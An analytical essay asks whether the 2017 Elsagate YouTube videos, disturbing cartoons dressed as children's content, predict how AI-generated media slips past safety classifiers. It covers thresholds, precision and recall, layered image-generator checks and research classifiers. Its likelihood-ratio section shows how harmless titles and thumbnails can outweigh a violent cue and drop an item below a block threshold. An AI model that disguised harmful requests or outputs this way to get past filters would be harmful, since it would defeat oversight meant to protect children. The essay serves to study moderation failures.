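# Harmful content with a harmless appearance: does Elsagate predict how AI-generated media gets past safety classifiers?

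## How automated screening works and what the Elsagate comparison predicts

In 2017, internet users gave the name Elsagate to a large number of YouTube videos that looked like ordinary children's cartoons but showed violence, sexual situations or frightening scenes. The videos often used familiar characters such as Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*, Spider-Man and Peppa Pig. Many got past YouTube's automated screening, and some reached YouTube Kids, the company's app for young children.

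Generative AI has since made it easy to produce cartoons, photographs, video clips and text in almost any style, and the companies that host or generate this material also rely on automated filters. Elsagate is a good guide to how those filters fail only if the 2017 videos got through because they looked harmless. They may have got through for other reasons, since a filter can also miss a violent cartoon because it is bad at detecting violence or because nobody wrote a rule against violent cartoons.

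### Surface and payload

The *surface* of an item is what it looks like at first sight: its style, characters, title, tags, thumbnail or wording. The *payload* is the part that makes it harmful to its audience. For example, in the official Peppa Pig series, a kindly dentist reassures Peppa. In *Something Is Wrong On the Internet*, the writer and artist James Bridle (2017) described a knock-off in which the dentist more or less tortures her, and which appeared on the front page of results for "peppa pig dentist". The pig, the dentist's chair and the title are the surface, and the torture is the payload. The following sections use *mimicry pattern* to mean a harmful payload with a surface that resembles permitted material.

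Harm here is relative to an audience. In YouTube's *5 ways we’re toughening our approach to protect families* (2017), the company wrote of content that "attempts to pass as family-friendly, but is clearly not", and conceded that some of it might be suitable for adults. Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019), in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, an early academic study of the videos, counted as disturbing anything aimed at children aged one to five that would earn a film rating of PG or stricter. That takes in injections and attacks by insects, which no filter built for adults has any reason to stop. (Other payloads in the genre need no such allowance: Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* lists gore, suicide, rape and cannibalism among the themes that users catalogued.)

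### From features to a decision

A *safety classifier* is a model trained on labelled examples to score items as harmful or harmless. It first converts each item into numbers called features. The classifier that Papadamou and colleagues built converts each word of a video's title into 32 numbers and the thumbnail into 2,048. It converts the tags in much the same way as the title, and adds the view, like and comment counts and details such as the video's length. A neural network combines these into one list of 2,137 numbers and returns four probabilities: that the video is suitable for toddlers, disturbing, restricted (adult material not aimed at toddlers) or irrelevant. Apart from the thumbnail, nearly all the input is *metadata*, meaning the information attached to a video, such as its title, tags, category and view count, and the input includes none of the video's frames.

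To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, and the system then blocks, restricts or forwards whatever scores above it. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company's free moderation model for software developers returns a score for each of 13 categories, such as graphic violence or instructions for self-harm. It also returns a decision, in the form of a yes-or-no flag, for each category and for the item as a whole.

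Two measures describe how well a given threshold works. *Recall* is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful. A harmless item that the classifier flags is a *false alarm*. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but usually causes more false alarms, and how much these lower precision depends heavily on how rare harmful items are. For example, in a set of 100,000 videos of which 1,000 are harmful, a classifier that catches 900 of the harmful videos and wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,000 has a recall of 90%. It also raises 4,950 false alarms, so only about 15% of its flags are correct.

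Rarity also makes accuracy a poor measure. On the same 100,000 videos, a filter that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission, but an outsider cannot work out recall from an overall accuracy figure. Precision and recall can also be hard to interpret in published research. Papadamou and colleagues reported precision of 0.82 and recall of 0.89 after merging their four labels into two, appropriate and inappropriate. Their accuracy was 84.3%, on a collection in which 28.1% of videos were inappropriate. That accuracy is too low for the precision and recall to describe the inappropriate videos alone, so they are probably averages over both classes, and fewer than 82% of the flagged videos may have been inappropriate.

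### Screening on a platform and in a generator

A platform such as YouTube screens videos that already exist, using their metadata, thumbnails and frames, and eventually viewers' reactions. YouTube says its automated systems learn from past human reviews and act alone only when they have high confidence that a video breaks a rule. In most cases, they pass the video to a trained reviewer. There are in effect two thresholds, a high one for automatic action and a lower one for human review. A harmless appearance that lowers a video's score from very high to middling therefore helps it little, because a person still reviews it. To get through, the video has to score below the lower threshold.

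*Hash matching* does not use scores. It recognises a known file, or a close copy of it, by a stored digital fingerprint. It suits material that people upload repeatedly, and it covers only what the owners of the fingerprints choose to include. Google's *Hash sharing* describes an industry database for terrorist content that originally covered only organisations on a United Nations sanctions list. For sexual abuse material involving children, OpenAI matches uploads against known files and uses a separate classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn to find uncatalogued material. A newly made cartoon or AI-generated image has no stored fingerprint, so only the classifier can flag it on its first upload.

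YouTube also relies on user reports. Any logged-in user can flag a video, and people review the flags around the clock. This is a weak safeguard for small children, who are unlikely to report what they watch, but YouTube still depended on it in 2017. According to The Verge's *YouTube says it will crack down on bizarre videos targeting children* (2017), algorithmic filters were the first line of defence for YouTube Kids. New videos typically took at least a few days to pass from the main site to the app, and the company hoped that users of the main site would flag the bad ones in the meantime. YouTube also told The Verge that videos its filters missed and users then flagged made up 0.005% of those in the app over 30 days. That figure excludes any bad videos that only toddlers watched, because nobody would have flagged them.

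The company that runs a generator sees the request before the item exists. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the sequence of checks in a current image tool. Language models first check the request against the company's policies and refuse it if it breaks them. A "safety reasoning model" then examines the text and any pictures the user supplied, and can stop generation. It also examines the finished picture before the user sees it. The generating model may also refuse the request itself or steer it towards something acceptable. This sequence has no equivalent of tags, view counts or an uploader's history, and no viewer can report the picture before it appears. The company also may not know whether the picture is for an adult or a toddler. Surface here means the wording of the request and the look of the result.

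OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) measured the layers separately for the previous version. In its standard mode, prompts written to provoke violations produced 3,112 images, and an automated grader judged 685 of them to break the rules. The check on the image caught 87.3% of those and the check on the prompt 77.2%. Together they caught 96.1%, which left 27 images. Had the two checks failed independently of each other, about 20 should have slipped past both. The gap is small, but it points the way one would expect if some items are hard for both layers at once, and an item with a harmless look and harmless wording is a natural candidate. (The published totals do not show whether the 27 were like that.)

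Two newer kinds of model increasingly do the scoring. A *guard model* is a language model trained to detect whether a prompt or an answer breaks a safety policy. A *vision-language model* takes images or video frames together with text and produces text, so a moderator can use it to describe what happens in a scene. Ordinary classifiers are still useful. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that reasons from a written policy, it said that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform it.

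### How a harmless surface could cancel a payload

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that 1% of uploads are harmful and that the system blocks whatever it scores above 10%. How far a cue should move the score depends on its likelihood ratio: how common the cue is among harmful items, divided by how common it is among harmless ones. Assume also that the cues are independent, so that among harmful items (and likewise among harmless ones) the presence of one cue makes no other cue more or less likely. The ratios then multiply:

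odds after the cues = odds before × ratio of first cue × ratio of second cue × …

Suppose a video starts with a 1% chance of being harmful, or odds of 1 to 99. Its payload cue is a needle going into a screaming character, which is 20 times as common in harmful videos as in harmless ones. This raises the odds to 20 to 99, a chance of about 17%, and the system blocks the video. Now suppose the same video has a nursery-rhyme title and a bright cartoon thumbnail, each one fifth as common among harmful videos as among harmless ones. Multiplying 20 by 1/5 twice gives 0.8, so the odds fall to 0.8 to 99, a chance of about 0.8%. The system now lets the video through, even though it still contains the needle scene.

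Lowering the threshold would not help much. The disguised video scores 0.8%, which is below the 1% the classifier would give an upload with no cues either way. Any threshold low enough to catch the video would also block every upload without cues.

A designer can instead give the payload so much weight that the surface hardly matters. If the needle had a ratio of 10,000 instead of 20, the same two harmless cues would leave the chance of harm at about 80%, far above the threshold. Scoring each frame separately and acting on the highest harm score, whatever the title, has a similar effect. Both methods need the payload to be among the inputs. A classifier that works from titles, tags and thumbnails never receives the needle unless the uploader puts it in the thumbnail.

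The independence assumption is also false for real videos, and it can mislead in either direction. Papadamou and colleagues gathered part of their collection from Elsagate keywords and channels, and 36% of the videos in that part were disturbing. Among those with "spiderman" in the title, 82.6% were disturbing, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 8 *towards* harm. (The sample came largely from a forum that hunted for such videos, so the ratio would be much lower on YouTube at large.) A classifier trained on examples like these could learn that a superhero and a syringe together are stronger evidence of harm than a syringe alone. But genuine children's cartoons often show visits to the doctor and the dentist, so a syringe may be weaker evidence when a cartoon pig is holding it. Finding out which of these a given classifier has learned requires testing it.

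### Five predictions

If harmful material gets through because it looks harmless, the following should be true of AI-generated media as well as the Elsagate videos of 2017.

1. Filters catch the same payload less often under a harmless surface than under a plain one. Everything else hangs on this, and a pile of disguised videos that got through cannot establish it. Somebody has to compare like with like: the same kind of violence, once in a cartoon and once without the cartoon.

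2. A person who views the whole item still sees the harm. If careful viewers cannot agree that an item is harmful, the trouble lies in the definition, and disguise has little to do with it. Elsagate passes this test only fairly well. Papadamou and colleagues had three people label each video and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect. They got 0.60 overall, and 0.69 between the two authors who labelled everything.

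3. Makers change the surface when a platform blocks the old one, and keep the payload. One set of characters gives way to another.

4. Tighter filters hit harmless lookalikes. A recent dispute has this shape, although the target was low-quality AI video and not disturbing cartoons. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reported that YouTube terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion views between them, and that human creators who never show their faces on camera say the crackdown penalises them too. Those are complaints from people with a stake in the matter, not a measured rate of false alarms.

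5. The surface also wins reach through search and recommendation. A title that resembles a popular cartoon's brings in viewers whether or not it has any effect on a safety filter.

### Evading filters and seeking reach

That last prediction complicates the others because it gives makers a reason other than evading safety filters to make a video look harmless. Choosing an appearance that lowers the harm score can produce the same video as choosing one that attracts viewers through search and recommendations.

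The evidence suggests that Elsagate uploaders mainly wanted to reach more viewers. Bridle described nonsensical titles that strung together brand names, nursery rhymes and "surprise egg" to get videos into search results, the sidebar and autoplay. Harmless channels did the same. Papadamou and colleagues likewise concluded that uploaders, possibly for profit, copied the features of good children's videos so that theirs would be recommended to toddlers. They also found that disturbing videos had a higher fraction of likes than suitable ones, and took this as a sign that someone was manipulating the rankings. The innocent thumbnails seemed designed to fool parents as well as children, and a few of the disturbing videos were in the Education category, where parents might look for videos.

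A video disguised to suit the recommendation system may still get past the safety classifier, even if nobody intended it to, because it presents the same harmless-looking cues to both. But the maker's motive affects which fix is likely to work. If makers want reach, a platform can remove their reason for the disguise by cutting advertising money or recommendations, even if its classifier gets no better. Makers set on evading the classifier will not care about advertising money and will keep trying different harmless appearances until one gets through.

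The motive also limits how far the Elsagate comparison applies to generators. Private requests to an image tool don't compete for search ranking. When innocent wording could hide a forbidden request, the obvious reason for it is evasion, unless the user meant the words literally.

### Three other explanations

A harmful video that looks harmless and stays online fits the mimicry pattern, but it also fits three explanations in which its harmless appearance doesn't help it stay online.

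The classifier may miss the payload even when it is undisguised, because some kinds of harm are hard to detect. OpenAI tested its moderation model on text with a measure that summarises precision across all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.950 on sexual content but 0.637 on threatening harassment. If a filter misses a good share of undisguised threats, then a politely worded threat getting through does not show that politeness helped. Without the like-for-like comparison in the first prediction, it is hard to rule out that the filter would have missed the threat anyway.

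An item may also get through because the rules permit it. In November 2017 YouTube was still introducing a policy to age-restrict videos that misused children's characters, and only after someone had flagged them. According to The Verge, the company did not want to ban other people's use of such characters outright, and argued that there was a place for satire about Peppa Pig drinking bleach. Such a video was a classifier failure on YouTube Kids but not on the main site, where the rules allowed it. In any later case, whether the classifier failed therefore depends on which rules applied where the item was found.

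Enforcement may also be slow. Even after a system gives a video a high score or a user reports it, the video can sit in a review queue for months. Papadamou and colleagues checked their labelled videos in May 2019 and found that 20.5% of the disturbing ones had gone offline. So had 9.65% of the suitable ones, so some of those disappearances had other causes. The disturbing videos had been uploaded an average of 942 days earlier, so YouTube had had time to review them. *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022) showed examples that were still available in May 2022, two years after the publication of a dataset that identified such videos. Disguise explains little of that delay, because researchers had already watched the videos, labelled them as inappropriate and published the list.

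## Elsagate on YouTube from 2014 to 2022

One of the best-known groups of channels associated with Elsagate began in 2014, when some friends in Canada opened Toy Monster, a YouTube channel of short, mild skits acted out with toys and action figures. The following summer they noticed a few channels where adults dressed up as superheroes, and they decided to do the same. One of the friends, who gave only the name Eric, told this story to the trade publication Tubefilter for *YouTube’s Latest Bizarre Trend Has Adults Dressing Up In Spider-Man And Elsa* (2017). Their most popular channel, Webs & Tiaras, opened in 2016. By February 2017 it had over five million subscribers and more than 100 million views a week.

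Its videos have music but no dialogue. In one, Spider-Man gives Elsa a pearl necklace, Catwoman tries to kill her with a poisonous gumball, and the story ends in a bubble-blowing battle to the death. Phil Ranta, an executive at the company that represented the channels, thought the lack of dialogue helped them abroad because children in any country can follow a story without words.

Much of this was merely silly. But The Awl's *The Ballad Of Elsa And Spiderman* described other Webs & Tiaras plots in which Spider-Man injects Elsa with brightly coloured liquid or Elsa gives birth. It also found imitators who went further. A channel called ToyFamily used the same costumes and bright thumbnails but showed Elsa in her underwear. YouTube still suggested such videos beside related children's material.

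Other makers used cartoons. The BBC's *The disturbing YouTube videos that are tricking children* (2017) counted hundreds of videos that put characters from Peppa Pig, *Frozen*, Doc McStuffins or Thomas the Tank Engine into unsuitable stories. Some were obvious parodies for adults, but many could pass for the real cartoon, at least to a child. Uploaders tagged such videos with phrases like "learn colors" or "fidget spinner" (a toy then in fashion), according to klicksafe's *Disturbing YouTube videos with famous child heroes*, a German guide for parents. CTV News in Canada reported in March 2017 that a child-friendly thumbnail might lead to an entirely different video.

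Some videos, though, had openly disturbing titles. The BBC listed "BLOODY ELSA: Frozen Elsa's Arm is Broken by Spiderman" among the titles on one of the hundred most-watched channels in the world. GBH's *Is YouTube's Algorithm Endangering Kids?* (2017) repeated the case of a mother who found her three-year-old watching "PAW Patrol Babies Pretend to Die Suicide by Annabelle Hypnotized". A filter could have flagged these videos from their titles alone, so either no filter was looking for such words or the cartoon names outweighed them. The use of "suicide" in a title also strongly suggests that the uploader's main aim was not to fool a safety filter.

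### One video from upload to report

The best-documented case is a fake Peppa Pig episode that the journalist Laura June found her three-year-old daughter watching. In the 24-minute video, a dentist with a huge syringe pulls out Peppa's teeth while she screams and cries. HuffPost UK's *'Peppa Pig' Spoof Warning To Parents After Risk Of Kids Being Tricked* noted that the pigs were green during the disturbing parts and that ordinary Peppa came back afterwards.

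YouTube's first chance to catch the Peppa Pig dentist video was at upload. The video's title, which Romper's *Disturbing Content Is Masquerading As Kids Shows On YouTube* gives as "#Peppa #Pig #Dentist #Kids #Animation #Fantasy", did not indicate anything disturbing. A classifier that scored individual scenes could have used the syringe and the crying as evidence, but YouTube probably had no such classifier for cartoons. In *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform*, Susan Wojcicki (2017), then YouTube's chief executive, wrote that the company had deployed machine learning against violent extremist videos in June 2017 and, after good results, had "begun training" the technology on other areas, including child safety. She wrote this in December, about nine months after the BBC's report on the dentist video. At the time of that report, YouTube also had no specific rule against putting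 children's characters in violent scenes.

Copyright matching could also have caught these videos if their ordinary parts came from the official series, but it was unreliable. Bridle's later book, *New Dark Age*, reports that earlier disputes had left some Peppa Pig parodies legally protected from copyright claims.

Bridle found that a search for "Peppa Pig" returned a front page almost entirely from the official channel, but the narrower search "peppa pig dentist" returned a torture version on its front page. The genuine dentist episode seemed to be available only on an unofficial channel, which probably made the problem worse. YouTube could have ranked trusted channels first, but its "verified" badge was a poor guide to trust because it meant only that a channel had more than 100,000 subscribers.

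June's daughter seems to have reached the video through YouTube's suggestions. *New Dark Age* explains how these worked. Once a new video had attracted some views, the system might recommend it, and a title and tags like those of other videos helped the system group it with them. With autoplay on, the next video started without anyone choosing it. Small children replay what they like, which gave the system a strong signal, and it could build a profile of them even if they had no account. The Peppa name and the "Kids" tag would have made this video a natural one to play next after a children's cartoon. YouTube could have prevented this by barring unreviewed videos from following such cartoons.

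It isn't clear whether the dentist video ever got into YouTube Kids, but similar ones did. In the app, parents had seen popular characters die in a car crash and others urinate on each other, according to Business Insider's *YouTube is reportedly pointing kids to thousands of disturbing, violent, and inappropriate*. An automatic scan decided which videos were suitable for the app. According to an undated Google help page, people review the videos on the app's home screen, while an algorithm chooses what appears in search and recommendations. If this was already true in 2017, children who searched or followed a recommendation could reach videos that nobody had reviewed. YouTube's statements at the time did not explain what the scan looked at, so nobody outside the company can say whether a harmless appearance lowered any particular video's score.

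The last check was a viewer, who could easily see the harmful content. June noticed almost immediately that something was wrong, while her daughter insisted that this was Peppa Pig. June wrote about it, the BBC followed up and contacted YouTube, and YouTube removed the channel in March. In November, Bridle found a torture version on the front page, in which Peppa turns into a series of Iron Man robots and dances. This may have been another copy of the same video or a different one. Either way, removing one channel had not cleared the subject from search, and the same disguise still worked eight months later.

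### Who made the videos, and for how much

The superhero channels had become full-time careers for Eric and his friends. YouTube automatically placed advertisements on videos and paid the makers according to how many people saw them. *New Dark Age* reports that the pop video "Gangnam Style" earned $8 million from its first 1.23 billion views, or about 0.65 cents a view. At that rate, 100 million views a week would bring in $650,000. Webs & Tiaras may have earned much less, because rates vary widely and many views carry no advertising, but even a tenth of that, $65,000 a week, would be a good living for a few people.

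Others saw the same opportunity. Davey Orgill, who ran a family video channel with his wife, told Tubefilter that he was amazed by the format's view counts and ordered some costumes. Within three weeks, their new channel had drawn 20 million views in 48 hours and began to earn a lot of money. The Awl traced the sexualised ToyFamily videos to makers of prank videos, who had apparently switched because the new videos drew more traffic.

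Some operations were much larger. The New York Times reported in November 2017 that a channel of counterfeit cartoons, Super Zeus TV, was linked to a website registered in Ho Chi Minh City. A man who worked for the site confirmed that his partners made the videos with a team of about 100 people. Vietnamese authorities fined the owner of a different channel. Many of the videos came from China, according to Techdirt, and the Chinese government later blocked search terms and closed at least one company involved.

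In Bridle's essay, republished by The Daily Dot, a friend of Bridle's who worked in digital video guessed that half a dozen people could produce animated Elsagate videos in volume by reusing character models and recorded movements. Boing Boing's *#Elsagate* (2017) reports that users of the Elsagate forum on Reddit identified a commercial program, CrazyTalk Animator, as the likely tool. So part of the production was automated long before anyone could generate a cartoon from a text prompt.

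Ethan and Hila Klein, who comment on YouTube culture as h3h3Productions, suspected that bots were inflating the views of Webs & Tiaras. Its makers denied this, saying that most views came from suggested videos and that the gibberish in the comments came from children banging on keyboards. No evidence of bots on those channels emerged. Bridle thought that bots accounted for many views of children's videos generally, but that many real children were watching too.

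### Two readings of the motive

The New York Times left open whether the videos had reached YouTube Kids by mistake or because "bad actors" had learned to fool its algorithms.

Some people probably did want to fool YouTube's screening. Common Sense Media's *What's the deal with disturbing YouTube videos* puts many of the videos in a genre called YouTube Poop, in which fans cut up familiar shows into offensive remixes. It says the makers wanted to impress other fans, mock children's entertainment and provoke YouTube by exposing weaknesses in how it serves up videos. They did this deliberately, but they were targeting recommendation as much as screening. Some members of the Reddit forum believed that the videos contained hidden codes and groomed children for abuse. Bridle's book says that if a network of abusers were behind the videos "we wouldn't know", which is true but isn't evidence for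 the theory.

Bridle's account does not depend on anyone planning to deceive a safety filter. Producers strung popular keywords together in their titles, and those keywords began to determine the content as well. Bounce Patrol, a respectable troupe of Australian children's entertainers, acted out "Halloween Finger Family" and "Australian Animals Finger Family Song" because those words brought viewers. Even human performers, Bridle wrote, "end up impersonating the machine". Other channels combined thousands of stock animations, audio tracks and keywords, apparently without anyone checking whether a given combination was fit for a toddler. Bridle compared this to the T-shirts with slogans about rape that went on sale online because someone had paired an unchecked list of verbs with an image generator.

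This account fits the evidence better. It explains why harmless and harmful channels used similar titles, and it matches what Orgill and Eric said about themselves. It also explains titles that openly describe disturbing content, such as "BURIED ALIVE Outdoor Playground Finger Family Song", which would make no sense if the titles were meant to hide that content. Bridle's one hesitation was that the videos seemed to take more effort than spam revenue could justify, but successful channels could earn enough to mostly resolve that concern.

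The idea that makers followed what the algorithm rewarded explains the violence and sex less well. The algorithm clearly rewarded Elsa and nursery rhymes, but it is less clear whether it rewarded injections. Tubefilter found that most of the sexualised superhero videos had only tens of thousands of views, far fewer than the tamer ones, though some had at least a million. The Verge had suggested in February 2017 that toilet jokes, pregnancy and the fear of getting an injection fascinate small children. If so, makers who copied whatever drew an audience would have included many injections. That is plausible, but nobody tested it by comparing similar videos with and without the disturbing content.

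Several critics concluded that the problem was the financial incentive to make these videos rather than the screening. The Register's *Better filters won't cure this* (2017) argued that indiscriminate advertising gave studios a reason to produce them. Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch, quoted in The Week's *Does ‘Elsagate’ prove YouTube is too big to control?*, likewise blamed a medium that pays "content factories" to produce "click fodder".

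### YouTube's response in 2017

In June 2017, YouTube introduced its first rule on Elsagate-style videos, which made videos ineligible for advertisements if they showed "inappropriate use of family entertainment characters". The rule covered violent, sexual or vile behaviour by such characters, even as comedy or satire. Videos that broke it lost their advertising income but stayed on the site, although people sometimes describe the rule as a ban.

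Engadget (2017) says that in August YouTube enforced a policy with nearly the same wording. YouTube's own posts mention only the June rule, so the August enforcement was probably a further step in applying that rule.

In early November, the New York Times article and Bridle's essay appeared within two days of each other. YouTube replied that such videos were an "extreme needle in the haystack". According to Techdirt, critics answered that the company should rely less on automated moderation for anything aimed at children. Bridle said the number of press stories and complaints from parents "utterly refuted" the claim that such results were rare.

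That goes too far, because a small share of a large number can still produce many complaints. Business Insider put the audience of YouTube Kids at more than 11 million a week. If each viewer watched 20 videos a week, and YouTube's 0.005% figure for missed and flagged videos in the app also applied to views, such videos would get about 11,000 views a week. The true number could be far higher, because recommendations concentrate viewing on popular videos. So the haystack reply could be accurate about the share of videos and still reveal little about how many children saw one.

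A few days later, YouTube announced a policy of age-restricting flagged videos on its main site. It relied on a team of volunteers and ordinary viewers to flag them, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Vows To Crack Down On Inappropriate Videos Aimed At Children* (2017). Age-restricted videos could not appear on YouTube Kids or carry advertising. Business Insider's *Under fire for pointing kids to disturbing videos* reported that YouTube said it had been working on the change for some time and was not directly responding to the press.

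YouTube went further on 22 November, when Johanna Wright announced in *5 ways we’re toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* that it had closed over 50 channels in a week and removed thousands of videos. It did so under guidelines about endangering real children rather than a rule about cartoons. The most prominent channel it closed was Toy Freaks, which had over eight million subscribers and where a father filmed his two daughters in gross-out and frightening situations. The penalty for videos with family characters and "mature themes or adult humor" was still age restriction. Wright noted hard cases, such as mainstream cartoons for adults or a grown man in costume at a comic-book convention.

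Her post also includes evidence against the idea that disguise defeated the filters. Since June, YouTube had removed advertising from three million videos under the rule on family characters, and it had just removed it from another 500,000 by applying the rule more strictly. Using some mixture of software and people, the company had therefore identified millions of videos that it thought broke the rule, though some of those decisions were no doubt mistaken. If any of those videos stayed open to children, the failure was in the penalty, because YouTube had already identified them and had only removed their advertising.

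Five days later YouTube gave BuzzFeed News a new set of totals:

| Measure | Total given on 27 November 2017 |
|---|---|
| Accounts closed | More than 270 |
| Videos removed | Over 150,000 |
| Videos with comments turned off because child predators had targeted them | More than 625,000 |
| Videos and channels "masquerading as family-friendly content" that lost advertising | Nearly 2 million videos and over 50,000 channels |

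The nearly 2 million is lower than Wright's 3.5 million, so the two figures must count different things. Only the advertising total refers specifically to videos that posed as family-friendly. The others belong to a wider campaign on child safety, and it is impossible to tell how many of the 150,000 removed videos were Elsagate cartoons. (Wojcicki's December post also has a total of over 150,000 removed videos, but those were extremist ones.)

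Dani Di Placido argued in Forbes that the number of hasty deletions proved YouTube's algorithms "utterly ineffective" at protecting young children. The deletions do show that a lot of bad material had been on the site. But YouTube had widened its enforcement guidelines only weeks before, so some of the deleted videos may have been within the rules as YouTube applied them when its filters let them through.

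In December, Wojcicki promised to bring the number of people across Google who work on problem content to over 10,000 in 2018. She also offered the campaign against extremist videos as a model. Staff had reviewed nearly two million videos since June, which helped train the software, and the software now flagged 98% of the extremist videos that YouTube removed. That figure leaves out the extremist videos nobody found, so it doesn't measure recall. It still suggests that a classifier could help YouTube a lot once YouTube had a clear rule and many human decisions to train it on. YouTube had neither for violent Peppa Pig cartoons in early 2017.

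YouTube Kids changed more slowly. Algorithms still chose most of the app's recommendations through 2018, according to ETCentric's *YouTube Kids Finds Right Formula to Improve Video Content*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. YouTube later had people choose them instead, which had some drawbacks, but the results seem to have been good. On the main site, harmful videos remained after YouTube's first measures. Cluley's *YouTube isn’t for kids* cites a WIRED report about a cartoon in which a woman with a Minnie Mouse head falls into an escalator and spurts blood while her children cry. The cartoon drew over three million views in a day and was available even in YouTube's family-friendly restricted mode.

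### Minecraft, Among Us and horror games

If the makers of these videos were hiding harmful content from YouTube's filters, we would expect them to have changed the disguise once the company started looking for Elsa and Peppa. Two later investigations seem at first to show that they did.

In March 2021 WIRED found dozens of disturbing or grotesque animated videos aimed at fans of Minecraft and Among Us, two games popular with children. YouTube displayed them on the games' topic and hashtag pages, which WIRED thought the company moderated poorly. In 2022 Newsweek found similar videos with characters from the horror games Five Nights at Freddy's and Poppy Playtime. These videos included date-rape drugs, school shootings and violence against children and women.

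The characters had changed, but much of the harmful content was familiar. Neither investigation established that the same people made the old and new videos, or that they had switched characters to get around a filter. Children's tastes had also changed. Uploaders had always followed fashion, as the fidget-spinner tags show, and someone who only wanted views in 2021 would have dropped Elsa for Among Us whether or not YouTube was blocking Elsa. The fake Peppa dentist video also suggests that uploaders may not have needed new characters to get past YouTube. Months after YouTube closed the channel that posted it, a similar video with the same character was doing well in search.

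WIRED said that its findings were not "a direct Elsagate repeat". The videos were not on YouTube Kids, and the 2017 purge had made it harder to target children in many of the more obvious ways. Much of the shocking material was also confined to the thumbnails. This is nearly the reverse of the mimicry pattern, because viewers see the thumbnail first, and a classifier that analysed it would have had the worst of the material as input. Horror-game characters are also a poor disguise because people don't expect them to be gentle.

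None of the videos Newsweek found had an age restriction, although YouTube's policy for restricting such material was by then more than four years old. YouTube replied that the videos had not appeared in YouTube Kids, the service it recommends for children under 13. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who studies children's safety online, argued that this was not enough because children could still reach the videos on the main site, where the moderation, labelling and age checks were poor.

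## Research classifiers trained on Elsagate videos

Outside researchers had no access to YouTube's filters, so several groups collected Elsagate videos and trained their own classifiers. Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2024 and uses small models that few people would choose today. The studies are still useful as history because they add numbers to the press reports, which mostly gave examples.

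The best test of whether a harmless appearance hides harmful content from a classifier would keep the appearance constant and vary the harmful content. For example, it could compare Peppa Pig videos with and without torture that have similar titles and thumbnails. The main studies were not designed to do this, although one partly did so by accident.

### 4,797 labelled videos

Papadamou and colleagues collected their videos partly through two Reddit forums. They turned post titles from the Elsagate forum into 64 search phrases, such as "minnie mickey pregnancy", and took YouTube's first 30 results for each. They also added every video from 33 channels that forum members had named. They drew another 83 search phrases, which were more innocent, from a forum that lists full cartoons available on YouTube. The remaining videos were random, popular or recommended by YouTube.

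Two of the authors and one of 76 students then labelled each video in a sample, and the majority label won. The team threw out the 4% of videos on which all three people disagreed. That left 4,797:

| Label | Meaning | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Aimed at children aged one to five, and fine for them | 1,513 |
| Disturbing | Aimed at the same children, but deserving a PG rating or stricter | 929 |
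| Restricted | Not aimed at small children, and unfit for anyone under 17 | 419 |
| Irrelevant | Acceptable, but of no particular interest to small children | 1,936 |

These labels depend on both how strong the content is and whom it is for. A mildly frightening cartoon counts as disturbing if it targets toddlers but as irrelevant if it targets teenagers. Annotators have to judge the intended audience from the characters, title and thumbnail, so the label depends partly on the video's appearance. This probably explains some of the disagreement between annotators, whose agreement score was a modest 0.60. Even a perfect detector of violence would therefore have made many mistakes on these labels.

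### What the metadata showed

Of the videos that came from Elsagate searches and channels, 805 were suitable and 857 were disturbing. The two groups shared much of their vocabulary. Of the videos with "elsa" in the title, 62.5% were disturbing, as were 78.6% of those with "peppa". The tag "cartoon" was even less informative, since 48.8% of the videos with it were disturbing. Google's image-recognition service also found similar things in both groups' thumbnails, mainly cartoons and fictional characters. Papadamou and colleagues concluded that no piece of metadata clearly marks a video as disturbing, and that a parent might have to check the video itself.

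That is fair for any single cue, but the cues had some value. In this part, 36% of the videos were disturbing, and "peppa" in the title roughly doubled the chance that a video was disturbing. But such a figure depends heavily on where the videos came from. Among videos from the ordinary children's searches, about 5% were disturbing, and a title word like "cartoon" (3.8%) meant very little.

Violent thumbnails had the same problem. In the Elsagate part of the dataset, 60% of the videos whose thumbnails Google's service rated as violent were disturbing. In the ordinary children's part, all the videos with such thumbnails were suitable, and the ones the team checked showed scenes such as Tom hitting Jerry. A filter that blocked every cartoon with a violent thumbnail would have blocked a lot of ordinary children's television.

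The team's classifier had four inputs: the title, the tags, the thumbnail, and a set of statistics and style details such as likes, video length and the number of swear words in the text. It did not use the video's sound or frames, so it had no direct evidence of anything the uploader kept out of the thumbnail and text.

The team retrained the classifier with different inputs to find out which ones mattered:

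| Inputs | Accuracy with four labels |
|---|---|
| All four | 64.0% |
| Thumbnail alone | 63.6% |
| Title alone | 45.9% |
| Statistics and style alone | 43.3% |
| Tags alone | 39.5% |
| Everything except the thumbnail | 45.8% |

Answering "irrelevant" every time would have scored 40.4%. The title, tags and statistics together beat that by only about five points, and adding them to the thumbnail made almost no difference. (Accuracy is a little harsh on them, because the team balanced the classes during training, which improves results on rare labels at the expense of the common one.)

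The thumbnail worked much better, but that doesn't mean it revealed disturbing content. Two-thirds of the irrelevant videos came from the random and popular sets, and a thumbnail is often enough to tell a pop video from a cartoon. A classifier could label many videos correctly that way without distinguishing a suitable Peppa Pig video from a disturbing one. The accuracy figures cover all the labelled videos, so they don't show how well it did on the 805 suitable and 857 disturbing videos that came from the same searches.

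The paper attributes the low accuracy partly to the similarity between disturbing videos and the others, partly to subjective labels, and partly to the small training set. All three explanations are plausible, and the experiment can't separate them. It supports only the narrower conclusion that this metadata was not enough to classify the videos accurately. When a classifier misses harmful content that was not in its inputs, we can't tell whether a harmless appearance would have outweighed that content.

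Metadata worked better for classifying whole channels. *YouTubers Not madeForKids* compared 559 channels that had posted at least one disturbing video with 779 whose labelled videos were all suitable. Its classifiers used details such as each channel's keywords, description, country and subscriber count. Given one channel of each kind, the best classifier would rate the disturbing one as more suspicious about 87% of the time. It did almost as well with only the information available on the day a channel opened.

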